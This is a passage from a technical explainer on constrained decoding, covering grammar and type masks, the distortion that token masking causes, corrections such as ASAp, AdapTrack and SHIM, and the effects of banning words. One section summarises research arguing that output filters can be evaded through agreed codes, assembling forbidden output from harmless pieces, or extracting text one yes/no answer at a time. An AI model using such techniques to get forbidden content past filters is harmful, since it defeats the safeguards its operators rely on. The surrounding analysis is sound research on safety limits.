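|---|---|---|---|
| Set of tokens | Nothing | The next token is " yes" or " no" | The order of tokens |
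| Regular expression | One of a fixed number of states | A date in the form 2026-12-05 | Matching brackets at any depth |
| Context-free grammar | A stack of unfinished parts | Well-formed JSON | Whether the code declared a name earlier |
| Scope and type rules | Declared names and their types | A function receives a number, not text | Whether the code does its job |
| Task rules | The state of the task | Every step of a plan is possible | Whether the plan reaches its goal, unless the rules include it |
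| Meaning | What a reader would understand | – | – |

Even at the same level, a more specific rule improves the output more. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar built from the required schema gave better results than a general JSON grammar, which gave better results than no mask.

The limit of context-free grammars matters in practice. *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) notes that such a grammar can require some a's, then some b's, then some c's, but can't require the same number of each. On three tasks with rules of this kind, the unmasked outputs of Llama-3.1-70B followed the context-free part of the rules 99 per cent of the time, but the full rules only 39 per cent. For o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, the figures were 99 and 95 per cent.

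#### Names

Computer code has the same problem with names, since a program can normally use only names that it has declared. Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B for code in TileLang, a language for programming graphics processors, and it produced this line:

`T.gemm(ictensor_q_newQ, B_shared, C_local)`

The grammar accepts the line because it allows any identifier in the first position, but the program never declared `ictensor_q_newQ`. In a similar case, the grammar allowed 32,451 tokens at the start of the name. Larger models also make such mistakes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repeatedly wrote `T.Buffer`, which belongs to a related language, instead of TileLang's `T.Tensor`.

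One method keeps a list of declared names while the model writes. When the model reaches a place for a name, the software rebuilds that part of the grammar to contain only the names on the list. The paper describing the method proves that no finite set of grammars fixed in advance could block every undeclared name and still allow every declared one, because there are infinitely many combinations of names a program could declare. The method was 11 to 18 per cent slower than XGrammar. It rules out undeclared names, but the model can still choose the wrong name from the list.

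#### Types

Code can follow the grammar and still break type rules. In the TypeScript code that Mündler and colleagues studied, only 6 per cent of compilation errors were syntax errors, and the other 94 per cent were type errors. In one example, CodeLlama 34B wrote `parseInt(num` and continued with `, 10)`. The result is grammatical but doesn't compile, because `num` is a number and `parseInt` accepts only text.

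To compute the mask, the software finds operations that turn a number into text, such as `.toString()`, and blocks continuations that can't lead to the right type. With the mask on, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` and completed the program correctly.

When models wrote new code or translated code from another language, the mask more than halved compilation errors. The number of programs that did what the task required rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 per cent in relative terms, so most of the repaired programs evidently had other faults. *ChopChop* (2025) offers a more general framework, in which developers can write their own rules about a program's structure and the software checks whether the unfinished text can still satisfy them.

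#### Task rules

SEM-CTRL, Albinhassan and colleagues' system, applies rules about the task itself. One of its tests is Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle in which an agent rearranges stacked blocks. The rules define when each action is possible. For example, the agent can't pick up a block if its hand is full. As the model writes the plan, SEM-CTRL tracks the state of the puzzle and masks every action that is impossible at that point.

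In a comparison on 50 problems, the researchers added one component at a time:

| Method | Llama-3.2-1B: valid plans | Llama-3.2-1B: correct plans | Llama-3.1-70B: valid plans | Llama-3.1-70B: correct plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Grammar mask | 0% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Task-rule mask | 100% | 6% | 100% | 40% |
| Task-rule mask and search | 100% | 76% | 100% | 98% |

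The grammar mask changed nothing, because both models already wrote their plans in the right format. Enforcing the task rules made every plan valid, but most plans still failed to solve the puzzle. For example, an agent can obey all the rules by repeatedly picking up a block and putting it down, without ever solving the puzzle.

Most of the correct plans came from the search, which tries many valid continuations and scores how close each one gets to the goal. This works because a program can measure that distance in Blocksworld. Albinhassan and colleagues could have written the goal into the rules, but each set of rules would have fitted only one puzzle. The checks are also slow, taking about 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem, and the time can grow exponentially in the worst case.

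### Why meaning is different

A developer might want a mask that blocks every output with a certain meaning, such as instructions for a crime. That would require a program that can tell, for any unfinished text, whether some acceptable continuation remains. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic rules, such as a list of forbidden words, from semantic rules about what a text conveys. They argue that a program can't reliably check semantic rules even on finished texts.

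Part of their argument concerns programs. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. As they concede, the theorem doesn't strictly cover real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. Virus scanners nevertheless face the same difficulty in practice.

In ordinary text, the same content can be worded in endlessly many ways. When xiao.lu banned four forms of "online", the model expressed the idea in Russian. Glukhov and colleagues prove a general form of this problem. Suppose a filter allows some texts and forbids others. A user can agree on a code with the model in which an allowed text stands for a forbidden one. The model writes the allowed text, and the user decodes it. If the filter must also stop coded versions but has no information about which codes the user knows, it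 has to forbid the allowed text too. The same reasoning applies to every text, so the filter has to allow everything or nothing.

The proof allows the word "thanks" to stand for an entire forbidden document, but the user must already have the document to decode it. A practical code, such as shifting every letter, has to work for texts the user has not seen, and a filter can often recognise the result as gibberish. The theorem is therefore too strong as a description of real filters, but it does show that the output alone doesn't determine what a text conveys to someone who knows how to decode it.

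Glukhov and colleagues also show that a user can build a forbidden output from permitted ones. For example, a user can request the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations, each part harmless on its own, and then combine them. A filter that examines one output at a time would allow every part.

Even if a mask allows only "yes" and "no", a user could extract a forbidden text by asking for it one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a text of 100 characters would take 800 answers. The model would have to cooperate, work from the same text in every conversation and convert it without errors, which the researchers expected in 2023 to be difficult for GPT-4. Any failure would come from the model's behaviour, because the mask would allow all 800 answers.

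### Rules over a closed set of actions

The argument about wordings no longer holds when the output can only be one of a fixed set of symbols with fixed effects. A robot controller that responds to four commands ignores every paraphrase of them, so a rule about the commands also restricts what the robot does. *Meta-Ctrl* uses this to generate robot plans with a formal guarantee. It handles the spelling of each action separately from the rules about which action may follow which.

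A mask can constrain computer commands in the same way. For git, a program that manages versions of code, Zhang and colleagues allow a command to refer only to branches that exist at that moment. When the model creates a new branch, later commands can refer to it too.

Glukhov and colleagues accept this exception for text too. A provider can restrict a model to outputs that people have approved in advance and, in principle, check every combination of them. They point out that this makes the model little more than a large lookup table, and that there may be too many combinations to check in practice.

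The guarantee also depends on an accurate record of the situation. If someone moves a block without the software registering it, the mask will allow steps that are no longer possible. If a robot receives several plans in a row, the checker has to carry its record over from one plan to the next. Otherwise, it may allow plans that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence.

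## Is a masked output the model's best valid answer?

A masked output is often not the model's best valid answer. Masking can lead to an output that the model gave very little probability, even when a far more probable valid one was available.

The standard for comparison is the conditional distribution. It takes the model's probabilities for complete outputs, drops the invalid ones and rescales the rest to add up to 1:

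p(x | valid) = p(x) / sum of p(x') over all valid outputs x'

If the model makes one valid output three times as probable as another, conditioning its distribution on validity keeps that ratio, but masking one token at a time generally changes it.

### Seventeen valid strings

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-bit string starting with 1, 17 strings in all. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the simplest case, a model that always gives 0 and 1 equal probabilities and stops after five tokens. Each of the 32 possible strings has probability 1/32, so the conditional distribution gives each valid string 1/17.

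With a mask, the sampler can choose either 0 or 1 first, since both can start a valid string, and it picks 0 half the time. After a first 0, the mask allows only 0 at every later step. The string 00000 therefore has a probability of 1/2, and the other 16 valid strings have 1/32 each.

Park and colleagues saw the same effect when they asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1. Without a mask, about 90 per cent of its strings ended in 1. With the mask for this grammar, only 30 per cent did, because the mask forced every output that began with 0 to become 00000.

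### What the mask leaves out

A mask checks only whether some valid completion exists. Exact conditioning also depends on how likely the model is to produce one. For a prefix h and a candidate token y, let c(h, y) be the probability that the model, running without a mask, would end up with a valid output after choosing y. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality. By Bayes' rule, the exact next-token probability is

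p(y | h, valid) = p(y | h) × c(h, y) / sum over t of p(t | h) × c(h, t)

Masking is equivalent to the same formula with every positive c replaced by 1, so a token that almost never leads to a valid output gets the same weight as one that always does.

In the uniform five-bit example, a string that starts with 0 is valid only if the next four bits are also 0, so c is (1/2)^4, or 1/16. After a 1, every continuation is valid and c is 1. The weight is 1/2 × 1/16 = 1/32 for the 0 and 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 for the 1, so the 0 has a probability of 1/17.

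The exact correction, written as a logit bias, adds ln c to each token's logit. This is the ideal bias Cohen and colleagues derived, with a reward of 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones. At the first step of the example, the bias is −2.77 for the token "0" and zero for the token "1".

The distortion can occur even when each token has the same number of valid completions. In an example from Alpay and Senturk, the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba", so each first letter leads to exactly one. The model starts with "a" 60 per cent of the time and "b" 40 per cent, but it completes a valid output 10 per cent of the time after "a" and 1 per cent after "b". The conditional distribution therefore gives "ba" a probability of about 6 per cent, but masking produces it 40 per cent of the time.

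Masking is exact at a given step only if every allowed token has the same chance of leading to a valid output. Calculating that chance directly is impractical because it requires adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations.

### How matrix_rank became matrix_power

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, give an example from programming. A developer is using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and needs a function that computes the rank of a matrix. The code so far ends with `torch.` and the model has to supply the function's name. Older versions of PyTorch called it `matrix_rank`, but in version 2.0 it exists only as `linalg.matrix_rank`. A mask allows only names that exist in the installed version:

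| Function name | Exists in PyTorch 2.0? | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0 |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The mask turns `matrix_power`, which multiplies a matrix by itself, into the most likely output. It happens in four steps:

1. The model gives the token `matrix` a probability of 60.46 per cent. The mask allows it, because `matrix_power` and `matrix_exp` are valid names.
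2. The sampler draws `matrix`, and an underscore follows.
3. The model now gives `rank` a probability of 99.59 per cent, but the mask removes it.
4. Softmax scales the remaining 0.41 per cent up to 100, and `power` gets most of it.

The mask gives almost all of the missing function's probability to `matrix_power`, which happens to share its first letters. The conditional distribution would instead divide that probability among all valid names in proportion to their original probabilities. Removing `matrix_rank` leaves 42.56 per cent of the original probability. If all the other candidates were valid, `linalg.matrix_rank` would have about 45 per cent of that remainder and `matrix_power` less than half a per cent. Greedy decoding with the mask is even worse, because it always writes `matrix_power`.

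Li and colleagues also give a general formula. If A(i) is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step i, masking gives a valid output x a probability of

p(x) / (A(1) × A(2) × ... × A(n))

When the mask removes a lot of probability at a step, A is small and the output's probability rises a lot. At the step after `matrix_`, A is 0.0041, which alone multiplies the probability of `matrix_power` by about 240. Masking therefore favours outputs that pass through a step where the model put most of its probability on forbidden tokens.

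### Measuring the distortion

Researchers usually measure the gap between the two distributions by KL divergence. For a target p and another distribution q, it is

KL(p, q) = sum over x of p(x) × ln(p(x)/q(x))

The KL divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to outputs that are common under p. In the uniform five-bit example, it is about 0.47 from the conditional distribution to the masked one.

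### Generating until an output is valid

Rejection sampling removes the distortion completely. The software generates an output without a mask, discards it if it is invalid and tries again. The outputs it keeps exactly follow the model's distribution conditional on validity, because it discards only invalid outputs.

Sampling until an output is valid takes 1/v attempts on average, where v is the share of the model's outputs that are valid. The uniform five-bit model needs fewer than two. But *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) puts v below 1 per cent in many structured formats, which means more than 100 attempts for each valid output.

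After each attempt, the paper's own method, CARS, goes through the text token by token, records every next token that would have been invalid at each point and excludes all of them from later attempts. Suppose the model writes `0++` under a small grammar for sums such as `1+0+1`. Excluding only that string removes 9 per cent of the model's total probability. CARS also excludes other invalid strings, such as all those that start with a plus sign, and removes about 63 per cent.

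CARS's results remain exact, but most of its attempts can still fail. Parys and colleagues tested it on fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs to find faults in other software. After 100 attempts, CARS still rejected 70 to 95 per cent of outputs. An older method that excluded only the errors it had seen rejected more than 99 per cent after 1,000 attempts.

### Learning from earlier outputs

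Park and colleagues' method, Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures (ASAp), keeps the mask, so every completed output is valid. It first estimates c = 1 for every allowed token, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. After each output, it works backwards through the text and replaces each prefix's estimate with the average of the estimates for its next tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

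If the first output in the uniform example is 00000, ASAp lowers its estimate for an initial 0 from 1 to 1/16. The next output is then 00000 with the correct probability, 1/17. The first output doesn't benefit, and the estimates apply only to further outputs for the same prompt.

Park and colleagues prove that the estimates, which never fall below the true values, converge to them. In practice, convergence can be very slow. The researchers generated 2,000 outputs for each of 36 problems with Mistral-7B. On one string-processing problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs, while masking produced only 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. ASAp had barely converged on that problem, and masking happened to favour the most probable output.

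*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the delay occurs because ASAp has to come across an error before it can exclude it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with output length. With many different errors, ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection sampling.

Sequential Monte Carlo corrects a batch of unfinished outputs, called particles, as they grow. After each step, the program weights every particle by the total probability of the tokens the mask allowed. It then redraws the batch using these weights, which duplicates particles with high weights and tends to remove those with low weights. In the uniform five-bit example, half the particles start with 0, and at each later step they have half the weight of the others. In a large batch, their share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17.

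A small batch gives only a rough approximation, and every particle needs its own run of the model. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of particles by training a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model. A program can calculate exactly how likely the simple model is to reach a valid ending, and use that probability to choose better tokens in the first place. The method works only for constraints that a program can track with a fixed number of states.

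### Going back in the middle of an output

AdapTrack, Li and colleagues' method, uses estimates like those of ASAp but updates them while the model is still generating text. In the PyTorch example, once the text reads `matrix_`, the mask removes 99.59 per cent of the probability at the next step. AdapTrack then recalculates the first step, which lowers the probability of `matrix` from 60.46 to 0.55 per cent. It keeps `matrix` with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 per cent. Otherwise it deletes the token and draws another, such as the `l` that begins `linalg`.

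The Antislop Sampler also backtracks when a forbidden phrase appears, whereas AdapTrack backtracks with a probability that depends on how far its estimates have changed. Li and colleagues prove that this preserves the relative probabilities the model assigns to the outputs AdapTrack has explored. For unexplored outputs, AdapTrack still treats every continuation the mask allows as one that will turn out valid.

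They first tested it on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 still has these functions but under longer names that start with `compat.v1`. The prompt did not reveal the version, while the mask allowed only the names valid in one of them. They also used 1,000 code files from GitHub that call such functions. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote the correct name with greedy decoding:

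| Test | No mask | Mask | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 names | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Version 2 names | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Code from GitHub | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |

These tests suit AdapTrack, because the model often starts with a name that the mask forbids later on. The gains were smaller on HumanEval and MBPP, two standard sets of short programming tasks, which Li and colleagues ran in TypeScript with the type-checking mask from Mündler and colleagues. The figures are the shares of tasks solved with greedy decoding:

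| Model | HumanEval: no mask | HumanEval: mask | HumanEval: AdapTrack | MBPP: no mask | MBPP: mask | MBPP: AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 44.7% | 47.2% | 49.7% | 36.4% | 60.0% | 63.8% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 56.7% | 52.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 34.0% | 34.6% | 36.5% | 48.7% | 45.9% | 47.7% |

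AdapTrack beat masking in all eight comparisons. The largest relative gains were 7.84 per cent on HumanEval, for Qwen, and 6.42 per cent on MBPP, for DeepSeek. These gains are modest in absolute terms. Qwen solved eight more of the 159 HumanEval tasks with AdapTrack than with masking.

AdapTrack takes moderately more computation than masking. In the TensorFlow tests, it ran the model about 20 per cent more often for version 1 names and 60 per cent more often for version 2 names. Going back at most eight tokens gave most of the benefit.

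### Masks that reject valid programs

StarCoder2 and CodeLlama solved more MBPP tasks without a mask than with masking or AdapTrack. With greedy decoding, a correct mask can't lower the score, because it leaves a valid greedy output unchanged. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the type checker.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, studied this checker in more detail. The checker does not support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions that appear later in the file, so it blocks valid programs that use them. The model then has to continue along an improbable path, and sometimes never finishes. They tested the same six models as Mündler and colleagues, who had reported a small gain from the mask. At a low temperature, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3 per cent of HumanEval tasks without the mask and 72.3 per cent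 with it, while Gemma-2-2B solved 35.7 per cent without it and 32.0 per cent with it.

Part of the loss came from a limit of 300 seconds or 1,000 tokens per task, which masked runs exceeded far more often. Fine-tuning the models on programs that fit the mask narrowed the gap. In a separate experiment with syntax rules, a complete mask increased the share of correct programs, with gains ranging from 2.5 per cent for a large model to 54 per cent for a small one. Incomplete masks reduced the share by up to 97 per cent.

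An exact correction would not solve this problem, because it restores the model's relative probabilities only among the outputs the mask allows. If the mask wrongly blocks the best program, resampling cannot produce it.

### Predicting dead ends in advance

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, estimates c before anyone uses the system. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 outputs without a mask and record whether each is valid. They then train a small predictor to estimate, at every token, how likely the output is to end up valid.

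The predictor uses the parser's state, the model's progress within the current grammar symbol, and the candidate token. After `(bv`, for example, the parser has registered only the opening bracket, but the unfinished symbol `bv` can only become one of three operators. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the logit of each allowed token. This is in effect a logit bias recomputed at every step, and the mask's guarantee still holds.

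The main test used Mistral-7B and 14 grammars for formulas about short binary numbers. These are the averages across the grammars:

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, candidate token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

Both full versions of SHIM had a KL divergence four to five times lower than masking. The logistic regression was even faster than masking, probably because it led to shorter outputs. ASAp's poor result reflects the researchers' limit of 100 outputs per grammar, set because longer runs would have taken too much computing time.

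The logistic regression came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did on three of four database queries, but masking was better on the only query that combined two tables. ASAp took about 84 minutes to produce a single output with the full query grammar, compared with three to four seconds for SHIM.

Training the predictor takes at most five minutes once the sample outputs exist, but a developer has to repeat it for each grammar and model. SHIM is therefore better suited to a format that an application reuses often than to a schema written for one request.

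The predictor also doesn't take the user's request as input. In the PyTorch example, `matrix` is a poor start for a developer who needs the rank of a matrix and a good one for a developer who needs a power. The parser's state and the candidate token are the same in both cases, so a predictor used for both would give the same estimate.

### When the model's own ranking is poor

Even an exact correction only restores the model's ranking of valid outputs, so it helps only if that ranking is good. In the PyTorch example, the model already ranked the right function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, second. If it had given that function almost no probability, the correction would have favoured another valid name. In the TensorFlow test, AdapTrack still missed 45 per cent of the version 2 names, although the mask allowed all of them.

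Training under the mask can change the model's ranking of valid outputs. In *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), the model generates four valid outputs for each training input, three by random sampling and one by beam search. A frozen copy of the original model, running without the mask, then gives each output two scores. One measures how probable the output is given the input, and the other measures how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs with above-average scores more likely, without needing correct answers to learn from.

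Tuccio and colleagues tested three Llama models on translating into written sign-language notation, classifying scientific abstracts and recognizing names. GrammarRL scored higher than ordinary masking with greedy decoding in all nine combinations of model and task, by an average of 9.8 points out of 100.

The experiments also show that an output's probability alone does not reliably indicate its quality. When the researchers rewarded only probability, the smallest model's score for recognising names rose from 43.5 to 59.7, but its score for classifying abstracts fell from 38.4 to 28.8. They found that this reward can favour generic outputs that drop information from the input. The reconstruction score counteracts this, and when the researchers used it together with probability, the model scored 39.4 on the abstracts.

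For recognising names, the largest model without GrammarRL training scored 85.7 with a mask and beam search, compared with 78.7 for GrammarRL, though beam search took about three times as much computation per output. A model trained with GrammarRL needs only masked greedy decoding, but it has to be retrained if the grammar changes.

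## What happens when the model prefers what the bias forbids?

If a bias forbids a token that the model strongly prefers, the model usually writes the nearest substitute the bias allows, such as a synonym, a translation or a misspelling. If no suitable substitute is left, it may give a wrong answer. The ban doesn't change the internal values that led the model to favor the token, so the same content can return later in the text.

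### Why the content survives

Tokens with related meanings often have similar rows in the matrix that produces the logits, so they tend to get similar scores. A ban removes one token but doesn't change the scores of related tokens.

Suppose a model is about to mention an online chat. It gives " online" a probability of 0.97, the Russian word for it 0.01 and " web" 0.005, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.015. Banning " online" multiplies the probability of every other token by about 33. The Russian word rises to 0.33 and " web" to 0.17, so greedy decoding would switch to Russian in the middle of an English sentence.

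The logit gap between the banned token and the best allowed alternative measures how far the ban pushes the model from its preferred output. A good alternative can exist even when the gap is large. For example, a model summarising a customer's request may score the customer's exact word far higher than an alternative such as "web chat" that would work just as well.

After the substitute, the network continues from the new prefix. The prompt hasn't changed, so whatever made " online" probable still affects every later step. Even a 2 per cent chance of returning to the same content at each step gives about an 87 per cent chance of at least one return in 100 steps. The ban stops these returns only if they use the forbidden tokens. But the substitute can also lead the text to another subject, and the content may then never become likely again.

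### "онлайн" and "twp"

The Russian example comes from a user, xiao.lu, who in September 2024 asked GPT-4o mini to summarise a short exchange in which a customer chose an online chat over a phone call. With "online" banned, the model wrote that the customer wanted to connect "via an онлайн chat". Other runs produced the word in Korean and other languages, and a ban on "free" led to its Chinese translation. Another user banned "experience" and got Korean, Chinese and Spanish words, but reported that other OpenAI models rephrased the sentence to avoid the banned word.

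Instructions did not solve the problem. When xiao.lu told GPT-4o mini to identify the language of the conversation and reply in it, the model wrote the whole summary in Spanish. An instruction to write in English made no apparent difference. Masking all tokens in non-Latin scripts would have blocked "онлайн" but not the Spanish "experiencia", which uses the Latin alphabet.

If a question has only one right answer, there may be no acceptable substitute. In an informal 2023 test with "two" banned, GPT-3.5 answered "How many hands do humans have?" with "four", while GPT-4 misspelled the right answer as "too" and "twp".

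Both cases are anecdotes about old models. They show what can happen, but not how often.

### Prose has synonyms, code has few

*Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026) studies the problem more systematically by banning the model's most likely tokens instead of a fixed list. Whenever the top token would begin a new word, the software masks the top few candidates, and greedy decoding picks the most likely token that remains.

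In ordinary language, the models could use synonyms or rephrase. In a test with 25 prompts, their average compliance with instructions did not fall, although some individual answers got better and others got worse. Under the same treatment, every model failed every short programming task from HumanEval in every setting, except for one task out of 102 that Llama-3.1-8B still solved.

Code leaves little room for substitutes. For example, a Python function cannot give back a result without the word `return`, and a variable needs the same name each time it is used. The test is much harsher than an ordinary ban because it blocks the model's first choice at the start of every word, but it does show that the damage a ban does depends on how many other ways there are to express the same thing.

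### A game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of forbidding words in the party game Taboo. Each card has a target word and five forbidden words, usually the most obvious ones for describing the target. The researchers copied 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two models, Gemma-3-4B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, to describe each target in at most 30 words. They ran gpt-oss-20b both with and without reasoning.

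They tried four methods:

- Prompting listed the forbidden words and told the model to avoid them and any word with the same root.
- Masking banned, for the whole description, every token that overlapped with the beginning of a forbidden word's stem. It did not restrict the reasoning.
- Backtracking checked each complete word. If a word had a forbidden stem, the software returned to its first token and blocked that token at that position.
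- Activation steering, which they tried only on Gemma, changed the internal values at one late layer. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal values into recognisable features, to find the feature most active for each forbidden word. They then pushed the model's values away from those features.

A description was valid if it contained no forbidden word, no related form and not the target word itself. The table also shows how often the target word appeared:

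| Method | Gemma: valid | Gemma: target used | gpt-oss, no reasoning: valid | gpt-oss, no reasoning: target used | gpt-oss, reasoning: valid | gpt-oss, reasoning: target used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 34.0% | 1.5% | 24.7% | 12.9% | 34.0% | 4.1% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 3.1% | 97.4% | 2.1% |
| Masking | 98.5% | 1.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 92.3% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 96.4% | 3.6% | 82.0% | 17.5% | 87.1% | 12.4% |
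| Steering | 55.7% | 1.0% | – | – | – | – |

Without a constraint, about two-thirds or more of the descriptions broke the rules, so the models did prefer the forbidden words. Masking worked best for Gemma and for gpt-oss without reasoning. For gpt-oss with reasoning, prompting produced about ten more valid descriptions than masking.

Steering acts earlier in the model's computation than a mask does, but it was much less reliable. Almost a third of the steered descriptions contained a forbidden word exactly as printed on the card. As Candussio and colleagues point out, a feature can represent a concept clearly and still have little influence on what the model writes.

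#### Leaked target words

Masking blocked all the forbidden words, and every description that still failed contained the target word. Using the target defeats the purpose of the game, but neither the mask nor the prompts prohibited it. With its usual vocabulary blocked, gpt-oss often used the most closely related word still available. Without reasoning, it used the target word in about 34 of 194 descriptions under the mask, compared with 25 with no constraint and six with prompting.

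Prompting probably helped because a list of forbidden words next to a target makes the game fairly obvious. A mask gives the model no such information. The developer could have prevented the leaks by adding the target to the mask, but would have had to think of doing so, and the model might then have used another unwanted substitute.

Masking also blocked many harmless tokens. One card had the target "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise, and its forbidden phrases included "per la miseria". The software treated "per" ("for") and "la" ("the") as forbidden stems and banned 2,171 tokens, compared with an average of 469 per card. Backtracking avoids this because it checks whole words, but for gpt-oss with reasoning it produced more leaks than masking.

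#### Could anyone guess the word?

A description can obey the rules and still be useless. The researchers therefore had both models guess the target from each description. The table shows how often the target's first token was among the guesser's ten most likely next tokens for descriptions by Gemma:

| Method | Gemma guessing | gpt-oss guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Prompting | 11.3% | 3.6% |
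| Masking | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Backtracking | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Steering | 21.1% | 5.7% |

Unconstrained descriptions were the easiest to guess from, since they could use the most telling words. Masking and backtracking lost less information than prompting did. Candussio and colleagues suggest that prompting makes the model overly cautious and vague, whereas blocking particular words pushes it towards less obvious but more precise paraphrases. Leaked targets can't explain masking's advantage over prompting here, because Gemma leaked equally few with masking and prompting.

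The advantage was less consistent for gpt-oss without reasoning. Gemma guessed correctly from 24.2 per cent of gpt-oss's masked descriptions and 18.6 per cent of its prompted ones, though the frequent leaks may well have helped. When gpt-oss was the guesser, it did slightly better with the prompted descriptions.

Human players guessed 24 of 63 targets (38 per cent) when software had blocked the forbidden words, nine of 29 (31 per cent) with steering and 15 of 64 (23 per cent) with prompting. With samples this small, the differences could be due to chance. But the players guessed 85 per cent of targets from each other's carefully written descriptions and 95 per cent from spontaneous ones.

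Some descriptions in the human part of the study also switched languages, a behaviour xiao.lu had reported two years earlier. Prompted descriptions stayed in Italian, but about 6 per cent of the descriptions generated with words blocked and 45 per cent of the steered ones switched, mostly to English, French or Spanish. Some descriptions were fluent but wrong. With the obvious words for semolina blocked, Gemma described a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear or light rain.

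### Banning "wait"

Banning words such as "wait" and "alternatively" should stop a reasoning model from checking its work if those words cause the checking. If they only introduce it, the model can still check its work in other words.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned such words with a method they call NoWait. They collected words that often began a new stretch of reasoning, including "hmm", "but", "however", "maybe" and "check". They then found every token that contained one of these words, removed obvious mismatches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and gave the rest a large negative logit. The table shows accuracy on three mathematics competitions before and after the ban, averaged over five runs:

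| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The answers became clearly shorter, while accuracy rose in five comparisons and fell in four. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, which is more than most of the changes on these tests.

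Other models lost more accuracy. On a test of reasoning about images, the ban shortened Kimi-VL's answers by 60 per cent and lowered its accuracy from 34.8 to 27.5 per cent. Smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost over 12 points on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues suggest that these models depend more on the structure of their training examples and no longer check their work properly without it.

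#### Did the checking stop?

In one of NoWait's examples, Qwen3-32B still checked its work twice with the words banned, first discarding a false solution and then testing its result against the original equations. Without the ban, it derived essentially the same algebra five times. Wang and colleagues conclude from a few selected examples that their method makes reflection more selective rather than preventing it.

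In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested two small models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They banned a broader list of words, including "I", "we", "let" and "perhaps", and separately asked the models to avoid the same words. GPT-5.4 mini then judged whether each answer still contained reflection, meaning that the tested model checked or reconsidered its reasoning.

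The 7-billion-parameter model continued to reflect after the mask removed the words. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, almost all of its reflective answers remained reflective. In one masked answer, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and corrected its result.

Prompting had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K, it stopped the same model from reflecting in many of its answers. But on MMLU-Pro, a collection of academic questions, the model sometimes wrote "wait" more often when prompted than it did with no instruction. How often a model writes "wait" is therefore a poor measure of how much it checks its work.

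The next table shows how often the first answer was correct. BIG-Bench Hard is a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks:

| Model and test | No restriction | Mask | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 61.6% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 32.7% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 23.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 33.1% |
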